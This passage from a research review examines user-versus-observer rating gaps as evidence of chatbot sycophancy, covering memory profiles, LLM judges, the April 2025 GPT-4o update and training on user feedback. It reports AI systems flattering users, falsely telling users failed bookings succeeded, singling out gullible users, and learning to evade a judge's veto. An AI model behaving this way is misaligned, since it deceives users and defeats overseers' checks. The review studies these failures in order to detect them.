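The paper reports Gemini's increase as "+45%", but the figure is a regression coefficient for a yes-or-no outcome, so it means an increase of 45 percentage points, from 30% to roughly 75%. The regression also has terms for gender and politics, so the rise for the average student may have been slightly different.

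Private context can't justify these increases, because the conflicts weren't the students' own and nothing in their histories had any bearing on who was in the wrong. Knowledge of the user may not be the whole cause of the increases. Unrelated synthetic chats, matched in length to the real histories, raised the rate by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. The memory profile also came with an instruction to personalize the reply, so the 45 points combine the effects of both.

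The students didn't rate this advice, but they did rate explanations that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini wrote of ten political topics, such as immigration and taxes. For each topic, they saw one explanation generated with their history and one without, and rated from 1 to 4 how closely each reflected their own views. They also judged each model's written guess at their politics. GPT 4.1 Mini's guess was broadly accurate for 71% of them and Claude's for 45%.

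On average, the history made no significant difference to how closely the explanations reflected students' views, but it did when the model had understood the student. When the model made a very accurate guess about the student, its explanations were closer to the student's views than when it made no guess, by about 0.24 points for GPT 4.1 Mini and 0.40 for Claude. In the conflict questions, there was no sign that agreement depended on how well these two models understood the student's personality. A model therefore seems to need accurate knowledge of a user to reflect their views, but not to take their side.

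An outsider could hardly have made the political ratings without knowing the students' politics. But the ratings measure how closely an explanation resembles a student's views, so they don't show whether it suits the student or leaves out the other side. The two explanations got different ratings 48% of the time, which is hard to interpret because no student rated two explanations that were both generated without history. Some such pairs would also have got different ratings, since a model's wording varies from one run to the next.

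### Why fit and flattery rise together

Suppose a user once told a chatbot that she left her last job because her manager humiliated her. When she asks about a tense meeting with her new manager, the chatbot can skip questions she has already answered and suggest steps she would feel able to take. It can also assume that the new manager is at fault, which may be what she wants to hear. The same stored fact makes the reply both more useful and more flattering. Subtracting the gap between her rating and observers' ratings of a reply written without the memory therefore doesn't separate the two effects.

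Language models seem to have trouble using only the relevant facts they have stored about a user. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had people and language models decide which facts about a user should influence the reply to a request. People chose about 20% of the facts, and the models chose 40% to 60%. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) attributes such errors mainly to "attraction bias", the tendency of language models to reuse and extend whatever is in their context. If so, any stored preference that the system retrieves will influence the reply, even when it is irrelevant to the request.

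The stored facts may also be wrong. When Zhang and colleagues examined 1,225 doubtful facts that a model had extracted from conversations, more than half were overgeneralizations, such as concluding from one translation request that a user is learning French.

Condensing conversations into memories appears to make sycophancy worse. In tests with synthetic users who held a misconception, *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy in models with memory systems than in models that simply read the earlier chats, and traced much of the increase to the step that extracts the memories. One possible explanation is that a summary keeps the user's belief but drops the chatbot's correction. Three of the five models in the student study also agreed with the user more when given a memory profile than when given the full history.

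Researchers can use some questions to rule out personal fit. *PersistBench* (2026) defines memory-induced sycophancy using questions whose answers should be neutral, factual and independent of the user's beliefs. Nothing about the user can make an answer to these questions more correct, so a shift towards the user's stored beliefs is sycophancy. A study of rating gaps could ask such questions with memory on and off. If the gap is larger with memory on, a better-suited answer is unlikely to be the reason, although users may still appreciate an explanation pitched at their level.

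*OP-Bench* (2026) includes another case that can be judged without relying on anyone's opinion. The user refers to something they supposedly told the chatbot earlier, and the chatbot goes along with it although its memory contains no record of it. Checking the memory is enough to show that the chatbot is wrong, even if the user is satisfied.

### How well a judge who knows the user can predict the user's choice

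If missing context explains most of the disagreement between recipients and observers, a judge who knows the user should rate replies much as the user does. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot replies two years before. Each person talked to four versions of a Llama model without knowing which was which. One was the ordinary model, one was further trained on everybody's pooled ratings, one was further trained on those and the person's own ratings, and one was given a written description of the person.

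Participants ranked the four conversations. GPT-4o then ranked the same transcripts in the role of the participant, using a profile of the participant's demographics, values and stated preferences. This compares a recipient and an observer on the same output, with an LLM judge in place of the human observer. The judge identified the participant's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The favourite implied by participants' own ratings matched the one in their ranking only 68.8% of the time. The judge therefore beat guessing by about a third as much as the participants' own ratings did.

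Part of that third may have nothing to do with the profile, since some versions were more popular with everyone. Kirk and colleagues did not have any judge rank the transcripts without a profile, so their experiment can't show how much knowing the user helped.

In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) had GPT-4 predict which of two replies a user preferred, using conversations from the original PRISM dataset. Their published counts add up to 72.7% accuracy both with the user's full profile and with only the single least important item in it. The rest of the profile did not improve accuracy, presumably because one reply was often better for almost anyone.

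In *SynthesizeMe!*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) removed most of the easy cases by keeping only questions that left room for personalization and pairs of replies on which five LLM judges disagreed. The table shows how often Llama 3.3 70B predicted the user's choice in the remaining cases from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous models.

| What the judge knew about the user | PRISM | Chatbot Arena |
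|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 56.7% |
| Demographics | 53.9% | – |
| Facts noted from earlier chats | 54.2% | 57.6% |
| A persona inferred from earlier choices | 53.8% | 53.7% |
| Examples of the user's earlier choices | 57.8% | 62.0% |

With no information about the users, the judge disagreed with PRISM users 45.6% of the time. The best information reduced this to 42.2%, a relative reduction of about 7%. On Chatbot Arena, the relative reduction was about 12%, with a margin of error of around 4 percentage points on each accuracy figure. Smaller models sometimes gained more from facts about the user, and *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that a stronger judge, OpenAI's o3, predicted PRISM users' choices better when given their stated preferences. Even so, a profile seems to remove only a small part of the disagreement over individual replies.

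Some of the remaining disagreement comes from inconsistency in the users' choices and from the judge's errors, not from flattery. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, GPT-4o ranked the transcript shown first as the best 33.8% of the time and the one shown last only 15.0%, although the order was random.

A gap study also needs accurate averages more than accurate predictions for individuals, and the informed judge was much better at averages. Its average scores for the four versions correlated 0.99 with the participants' averages. But it reversed the order of the two specially trained versions, ranking the one trained on each person's own ratings below the other. Participants had rated that version higher by only 1.46 points out of 100, so the reversal could easily be chance, but this lead was the part of the result due to individual fit.

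### Human outsiders with a profile

People do not seem to be much better than language models at predicting someone's opinions from a profile. Dong and colleagues gave online workers profiles of people who had answered an opinion survey and asked them to predict each person's answers. The majority of three workers was right 63.3% of the time and GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. This is only indirect evidence about ratings of AI replies, because the survey asked for opinions on social questions.

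Dong and colleagues blame what they call persona sparsity: a profile often lacks the facts that matter for the question. For example, it's hard to predict what someone likes to drink from knowing that they're a doctor. GPT-4's confidence partly reflected whether the profile was informative enough. It was right on 79% of its 48 confident answers and 59% of the rest. A gap study should therefore let informed observers answer "can't tell", so that researchers don't mistake their guesses for disagreement with the recipient.

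In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two outsiders judged which of two systems the user would find more satisfying, or whether the two were about the same. They agreed only 47.4% of the time. Longer briefings may not help much. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) asked annotators to compare replies from the perspective of someone else's persona, and some admitted to skimming long replies. On personalized requests, pairs of annotators agreed 40% of the time, but that figure comes from only 24 comparisons.

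Outsiders and LLM judges can agree on which reply suits a user even when the user would disagree. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine graduate students chose the more personalized and useful of two replies for a given profile, and an LLM judge agreed with their majority 90% of the time. This suggests the judge and the students read the profile the same way. The users described in the profiles didn't rate the replies, so they might have disagreed with both.

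An LLM judge with a profile can also overrate replies that merely look personalized. Zhang and colleagues showed human annotators and LLM judges a generic reply and a personalized one, along with the relevant facts about the user. The annotators considered 54.6% of the personalized replies no better than the generic ones, while all the LLM judges rated the personalized replies higher than people did. Several judges gave a reply a higher rating just for mentioning a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning...", which made almost no difference to the annotators' ratings. The study collected only observers' ratings, and the annotators may have missed some real fit because they didn't know the users either.

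Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) did ask the users in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*. Twenty-one computer scientists tried a tool that writes research reports based on papers they had chosen, and were satisfied with 73% of what it produced. The researchers then gave four LLM judges the same material the users had seen and asked them to predict which outputs users had disliked. No judge did significantly better than always predicting the more common answer. Some complaints would be hard for any outsider to anticipate, such as the complaint that a statement about the user's research was accurate but unimportant to them.

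### What a briefing leaves out

An informed observer can learn from a single sentence that a user has debts, can't drive or has already spoken to her supervisor. Taste and tacit knowledge are harder to convey, because users often recognize what they want without being able to describe it. One early tester of Balepur and colleagues' tool said of their own profile, "It captures exactly what I have in mind but haven't expressed". Earlier choices carry some of this information, which may be why examples of them helped Ryan and colleagues' judge more than demographics did. Besides a list of facts, observers could read three or four pairs of replies with the user's choices marked.

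A briefing can also bias the observer in the user's favour, even when it is entirely true. If the wedding guest's briefing describes at length how frightening the seizure was, an observer may forgive the chatbot for praising everything he says. Researchers could measure this by giving one group of observers a bare list of facts and another group the same facts in the user's own words. If the second group rates agreeable replies higher than the first does, but rates plain ones about the same, the user's account has probably made them more tolerant of flattery.

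Observers briefed with the chatbot's memory profile may also accept its mistakes. If the chatbot has wrongly concluded that a user is an expert and praises her expertise, an observer who reads the same profile will think the praise is deserved. Balepur and colleagues let users correct their profiles before the tool used them, and a profile needs the same check before observers see it. But a user may be slow to delete a flattering mistake, so claims about ability need some evidence from outside the profile.

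### Privacy

Users are often least willing to let strangers read the conversations where context matters most. Jain and colleagues promised students that their individual questions would stay confidential, and let them delete any they didn't want to share. Only six students did, deleting 14 questions in all. The students may have asked little that was sensitive, or they may have taken sensitive questions to a different chatbot, in which case the study had few of the conversations where flattery might do the most harm. Of the 80 students invited, 50 signed the consent form, and the other 30 may have been more private.

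Linking a user's conversations increases the privacy risk. Forty chats by the same person may together reveal an illness, an employer and a home town, even if no single chat identifies the user. Removing these details protects the user, but it can also remove the reason a reply was good. The conversations may also mention other people, such as the user's sister or manager, who have not agreed to take part.

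A short briefing that the recipient approves line by line exposes much less than a full history and may also be more acceptable. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, participants rated the acceptability of personalizing a chatbot from what users deliberately tell it at 74.2 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for personalizing it from inferences about chat history, demographics or psychological traits. An LLM judge could read the full history without any stranger seeing it, but the company would have to process private conversations for a new purpose, and the judge's ratings would have the weaknesses already described.

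### Signs that separate fit from flattery

One possible sign is whether the recipient still prefers the personalized reply after seeing a plain one. Participants in PRISM-X saw all four versions side by side, which partly tests this, and they still gave more sycophantic replies higher ratings. An AI grader scored the replies from 1 to 10 for several traits. After allowing for length, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with 2.25 more rating points out of 100, and each extra point of specificity (concrete, tailored content) with 4.88. The two specially trained versions scored about half a point higher on both traits, which would add roughly 1.1 rating points for sycophancy and 2.2 for specificity. These are correlations, but they suggest that a preference can persist after the comparison and still be partly due to flattery.

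Asking people whether a reply feels personal isn't enough to show whether it was fitted to them. Participants thought the version trained on pooled ratings was more personalized than the ordinary model, although it couldn't distinguish between participants. They thought the version given a written description of each participant was less personalized than the other two, perhaps because its replies were shorter.

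If approval of a personalized reply fades faster than approval of plain replies, that points to flattery, because the man who can't drive should still be glad of the train suggestion a month later. Lasting approval doesn't prove that a reply fit the user, though, because a delay can also strengthen the effect of flattery, as it did in Chan and Sengupta's coupon experiment.

Knowing the outcome gives the recipient evidence that neither rater had at first. Balepur and colleagues note that users who rate a research report have to predict how useful it will be, and recommend following users for longer and recording measures such as time taken and citations opened. For the database administrator, the outcome almost settles whether the advice was good, since the query either speeds up or doesn't. For someone who resigned on a chatbot's advice, the outcome depends largely on luck, and she may defend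 the decision because she has already made it.

Researchers can also give the model the wrong person's profile as a check. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a test that compares replies generated with no profile, with the user's own profile, and with the profile of someone as different as possible. If both profiles make the model agree with the user more, the extra agreement doesn't come from knowing the user. If only the user's own profile does, the cause could be a better fit to the user or flattery tailored to them, which researchers still have to tell apart.

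Researchers could separate fit from flattery by writing four versions of each reply, with and without the relevant fact about the user, and with and without unwarranted praise. For a user who has had a seizure, two versions would suggest the train and two would suggest driving, and one of each pair would add a remark about what a wonderfully thoughtful guest he is. His preference for the train over driving measures fit, and his preference for replies with the remark measures flattery. Observers who know about the seizure should also prefer the train, but they have less reason to prefer the praise.

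This works less well for the doctoral student, because the encouragement is what suits him and removing it would make the reply worse. It would help to ask him before the chat whether he wants criticism, reassurance or both, and to show observers his answer. They could then judge whether the reassurance was true and whether he had asked for it. If he asked for criticism, received only encouragement and still rated the reply 7, personal fit is a much less likely explanation for his rating.

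## Rating gaps in deployed products and in training

Companies that run chatbots collect recipients' ratings through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each reply. They use these ratings to decide which version of a model to release, and sometimes to train the next one. If flattery raises the ratings, training on them can make the chatbot flatter more.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

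On Friday, 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training in more detail. During reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting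 sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so the ratings were probably only part of the cause.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. But some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' reactions and released the model, a decision it later called wrong. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over the testers.

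This comparison is indirect, and the testers weren't quite observers. They had their own conversations with the model, so its replies were addressed to them, although they presumably had less at stake than someone asking for help with a real problem. They also knew OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, and trained raters tend to be stricter than lay ones. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI published no figures from the A/B test or the testers, so we can't estimate how much the two groups' judgments differed.

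A planned comparison would have needed only a few additions to the A/B test, which already had one group of users on each version. OpenAI could have asked users in both groups to rate a reply from 1 to 7 and to let observers read the conversation. The observers would then have answered the same question without knowing which version wrote the reply. Under the earlier assumptions about random error, a study with three observers per conversation would need about 800 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a relative gap of 0.2 points. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, far more than such a study would need.

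Such a study couldn't have shown how sycophantic the old version already was. OpenAI would also have needed trained raters to check a sample of replies for behaviours that other observers might miss, such as encouraging an impulsive decision.

Users' feedback may have become less favourable after the release. OpenAI says that it monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, over the weekend, and that by Sunday the model's behaviour was clearly falling short of its expectations. It doesn't say whether thumbs-up rates fell. If feedback did worsen, a few days of praise for everything may have made the pattern obvious, or users may have compared their conversations online, as the Reddit users who tested ChatGPT for sycophancy did. Either way, approval in the A/B test would have been a poor guide to what users thought soon afterwards.

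OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its pre-release checks, give hands-on testing more weight, and treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an "alpha" phase in which users could volunteer to try a model early and comment on it, which would add recipients but no observers. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions asking outsiders to rate the conversations that users had rated.

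### Users' ratings of conversations that an LLM judge flagged

Researchers at Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and elsewhere have compared users' ratings with an LLM judge's assessments on a much larger scale. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studies "disempowerment potential", which a conversation has if it could give the user false beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgments with the chatbot's, or lead the user to act against their own values.

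To find out how common this is, they sampled about 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations of little relevance. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining 110,233 from "none" to "severe" for each kind of risk. The most common severe risk was that of false beliefs, found in 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. It usually came from sycophantic agreement with what the user already believed, and rarely from outright invention. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

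The users' ratings come from a different sample, 563,612 conversations between October 2024 and November 2025 in which a user clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. The share was higher in conversations with a moderate or severe risk, for all three kinds of risk.

The comparison is indirect because the judge and the users rated different things. Opus 4.5 assessed whether a conversation could mislead or disempower the user, not whether it deserved a thumbs-up. If observers would rate the flagged conversations lower, users' higher approval of them implies a positive relative gap. But the judge might flag a conversation and still rate the reply as helpful. Sharma and colleagues could test this by having the judge and some human observers give each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

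### Why flagged conversations might get better ratings anyway

The judge's instructions partly produce this result. Under the criteria for false beliefs, a conversation is severe when the user rarely or never disputes what the chatbot says, and disagreement from the user generally lowers the severity rating. The instructions for the first screening also list excessive gratitude as a reason to look closer. Users who argue with a chatbot are probably more likely to click thumbs-down, and grateful users to click thumbs-up. So the judge was more likely to flag conversations with contented users, even when the chatbot had behaved no worse. Removing the users' reactions before the judge reads the chatbot's messages would reduce this problem.

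Conversation length is another possible explanation. The summaries of flagged conversations often describe dozens or hundreds of exchanges. People who dislike a chatbot's answers tend to leave, so those who stay for a hundred exchanges mostly like them. A fairer comparison would be between flagged and unflagged conversations of similar length.

Timing probably explains a little of the difference. The share of positive ratings rose from about 74% in the last quarter of 2024 to about 83% in the third quarter of 2025, and flagged conversations also became more common, especially after May 2025. If flagged conversations were twice as common from June 2025 onwards as before, timing alone would make about 80.7% of their ratings positive, 0.9 points above the overall figure. Comparing conversations from the same month would remove this effect. Topic seems to matter less, since Sharma and colleagues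 found the same pattern in every subject area.

People also choose whether to leave a rating. Suppose half of the users who ask about software are pleased with their conversations, as are half of those who ask about relationships. If pleased and displeased users are equally likely to rate conversations about software, 50% of those ratings will be positive. But if pleased users are twice as likely as displeased ones to rate conversations about relationships, 67% of those ratings will be positive. A company could measure this difference in response rates by asking a random sample of users for a rating and following up with those who ignore the request.

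The judge also made mistakes. Sharma and colleagues compared its ratings with one person's 350 ratings of 50 conversations. The ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. Because the approval analysis separates "moderate" from "mild", even an error of one level can put a conversation in the wrong group. Random errors of this kind would make the difference in approval look smaller than it is, because they mix ordinary conversations into the flagged group. Errors that depend on how satisfied the user sounds could make it look larger.

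### Users who appeared to have acted on a reply

Some conversations contained signs that the harm had already happened. In the December sample, 0.048% of conversations showed a user adopting a false belief, often with signs of acting on it, and 0.018% showed a user taking an action that didn't reflect their values. For example, some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then returned to say it hadn't sounded like them.

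Among the rated conversations, approval was above average where users had adopted false beliefs and well below average where they had acted against their values. The definitions of these categories explain part of both the higher and the lower approval. The judge identified many of the regretted actions from complaints such as "you made me do stupid things", while the signs of a false belief included remarks close to praise, such as "you've opened my eyes". The difference therefore does not by itself show that recipients correct their ratings once they see the results.

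Sharma and colleagues also report low approval where users had adopted moral judgments that weren't their own. This result deserves little weight because they found no confirmed example to check the judge against and no cases among the 1.5 million conversations.

The data also omit users who never came back. Someone might click thumbs-up on a draft message, send it, regret it that evening and not mention it to Claude again, so the rating would remain positive. Most of the users with false beliefs continued their conversations and still held those beliefs, so asking them for a second rating might not reveal the problem either. An observer who knew only what the user had written about the supposed conspiracy would at least have less reason to want it confirmed.

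### A model trained on simulated users' approval

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when training rewards a chatbot for users' approval. They used a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had other language models play the users. In each round, the chatbot talked to many simulated users and was then trained to give more replies like the ones they had liked and fewer like the ones they had disliked. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

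The chatbot learned to encourage users who described a destructive habit they wanted to continue. It also learned to tell users that it had booked the ticket they asked for when the booking system had returned an error. These users couldn't see the error, so they were pleased.

In that version of the experiment, every user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then changed most of the users with destructive habits so that they sensibly disliked having those habits encouraged. Even when only 2% still rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't say that the users were gullible.

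Averaging the rating gap across all users would almost completely hide this. Suppose the trained chatbot produces a relative gap of 3 points for the susceptible 2% of users and none for the rest. The overall relative gap would then be 0.06 points, and researchers would need about 9,000 conversations with each version of the chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A 3-point gap would be unmistakable with 100 conversations per version from susceptible users alone.

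Finding those users is harder outside a simulation. An LLM judge could check conversations for signs of vulnerability, but vulnerable users are not always the ones who reward bad advice. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one Claude conversation in 300, so collecting 100 such conversations would mean screening about 30,000.

Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also missed much of the problem, as the trained models often scored about the same as the original. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved some of these scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

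The simulated users may have been easier to please than real ones. Williams and colleagues argue that a model can learn to give bad replies even if only a small minority of users reward them, but they didn't test this with real users, partly for ethical reasons. A real product, GPT-4o, later became sycophantic after an update in which OpenAI added users' ratings to its training. But OpenAI described a general change in the model's behaviour and didn't report that the model had singled out susceptible users.

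A later test of a different kind of reward produced a milder result. Developers often train a preference model on people's judgments to score replies, then use its scores as a reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 replies to each of 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers, and the preference model picked the best reply to each prompt. Its choices were about as disempowering as the replies in general. Picking among finished replies is a weaker test than training because the chatbot can't learn new ways of earning a high score.

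Some of the preference model's choices are also defensible. In one example, an overwhelmed user who hadn't eaten asked the chatbot to "just decide for me". Both replies recommended food, a short break and then more work. One only gave instructions, and the grader classed it as disempowering, but the preference model scored it 0.84. The other ended by asking what felt more doable, and scored −0.14. Many observers might have made the same choice, because the user had asked for a decision.

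### What happens when observers' approval becomes the target

If training on users' approval encourages flattery, one remedy is to subtract some or all of the rating gap from the user's rating and train on the result. This penalty gives observers more influence. Subtracting the whole gap leaves exactly the observers' rating, and subtracting half leaves the average of the user's and the observers' ratings. The penalty's success therefore depends on what observers like.

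The table shows three invented replies, each with a shared quality of 4 on a 7-point scale. The user rates each one 5. The first suits her needs, the second flatters her so crudely that observers rate it lower, and the third flatters her in a way that most observers also enjoy.

| Reply | User's rating | Observers' rating | Rating gap | Reward after subtracting half the gap | Reward after subtracting the whole gap | Reward after subtracting twice the gap |
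|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suits the user, no flattery | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Crude flattery | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 4.25 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Flattery that observers enjoy | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.6 |

All three penalties discourage the crude flattery, which is an improvement. But under each of them the subtle flattery scores higher than the reply that suits the user, and a heavier penalty increases the difference. As training continued, the average rating gap could shrink while the chatbot flattered users as much as before and adapted less to their individual needs.

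Williams and colleagues saw something similar when they used an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, to veto training conversations it classified as harmful, however much the user had liked them. They tried several versions, including one that gave the judge a list of principles and one that trained the chatbot to avoid the vetoed replies. The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every case.

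In the booking experiment, the veto stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. The judge let these replies through, and users didn't mind them. A small gap between the users' approval and the judge's would have been misleading, because the chatbot was still hiding the error.

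The vetoes also failed in some cases where the judge could recognize harm. When users described destructive habits, the judge removed much of the obviously harmful advice, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from the borderline replies that remained. Each of these replies may have looked acceptable on its own, but if they all leaned slightly towards what the user wanted to hear, training would have reinforced that tendency.

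Observers are still harder to exploit than users in one respect. Williams and colleagues point out that a chatbot usually has no information about the person who will later review its reply, so it can't tailor its flattery to that person. It can only learn what works on reviewers in general, but that can be enough to mislead them. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead outside reviewers about factual questions and computer code. An LLM judge may be easier to exploit than a changing group of people, since any weakness it has will still be there in the next round.

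Showing observers the chatbot's private reasoning might not help much. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, even when it planned to manipulate them. An observer who took this reasoning at face value could rate the reply more favourably.

Developers who train on observers' ratings should therefore measure the gap with different observers, whose ratings never influence training. Suppose training raises the first group's average rating from 4.0 to 4.8 but the second group's only from 4.0 to 4.1. Most of the apparent improvement then came from the model learning what the first group liked. The second group's ratings will also become less useful if developers keep using them to choose between versions of the model, because this favors versions that happen to please that group.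 LLM judges make a poor second group if they share the first group's blind spots.

Records of what happened can provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's approval. For the booking chatbot, a developer could count how many users got either a ticket or an honest explanation of why not. Both the false confirmations and the remarks about the weather would lower that number.
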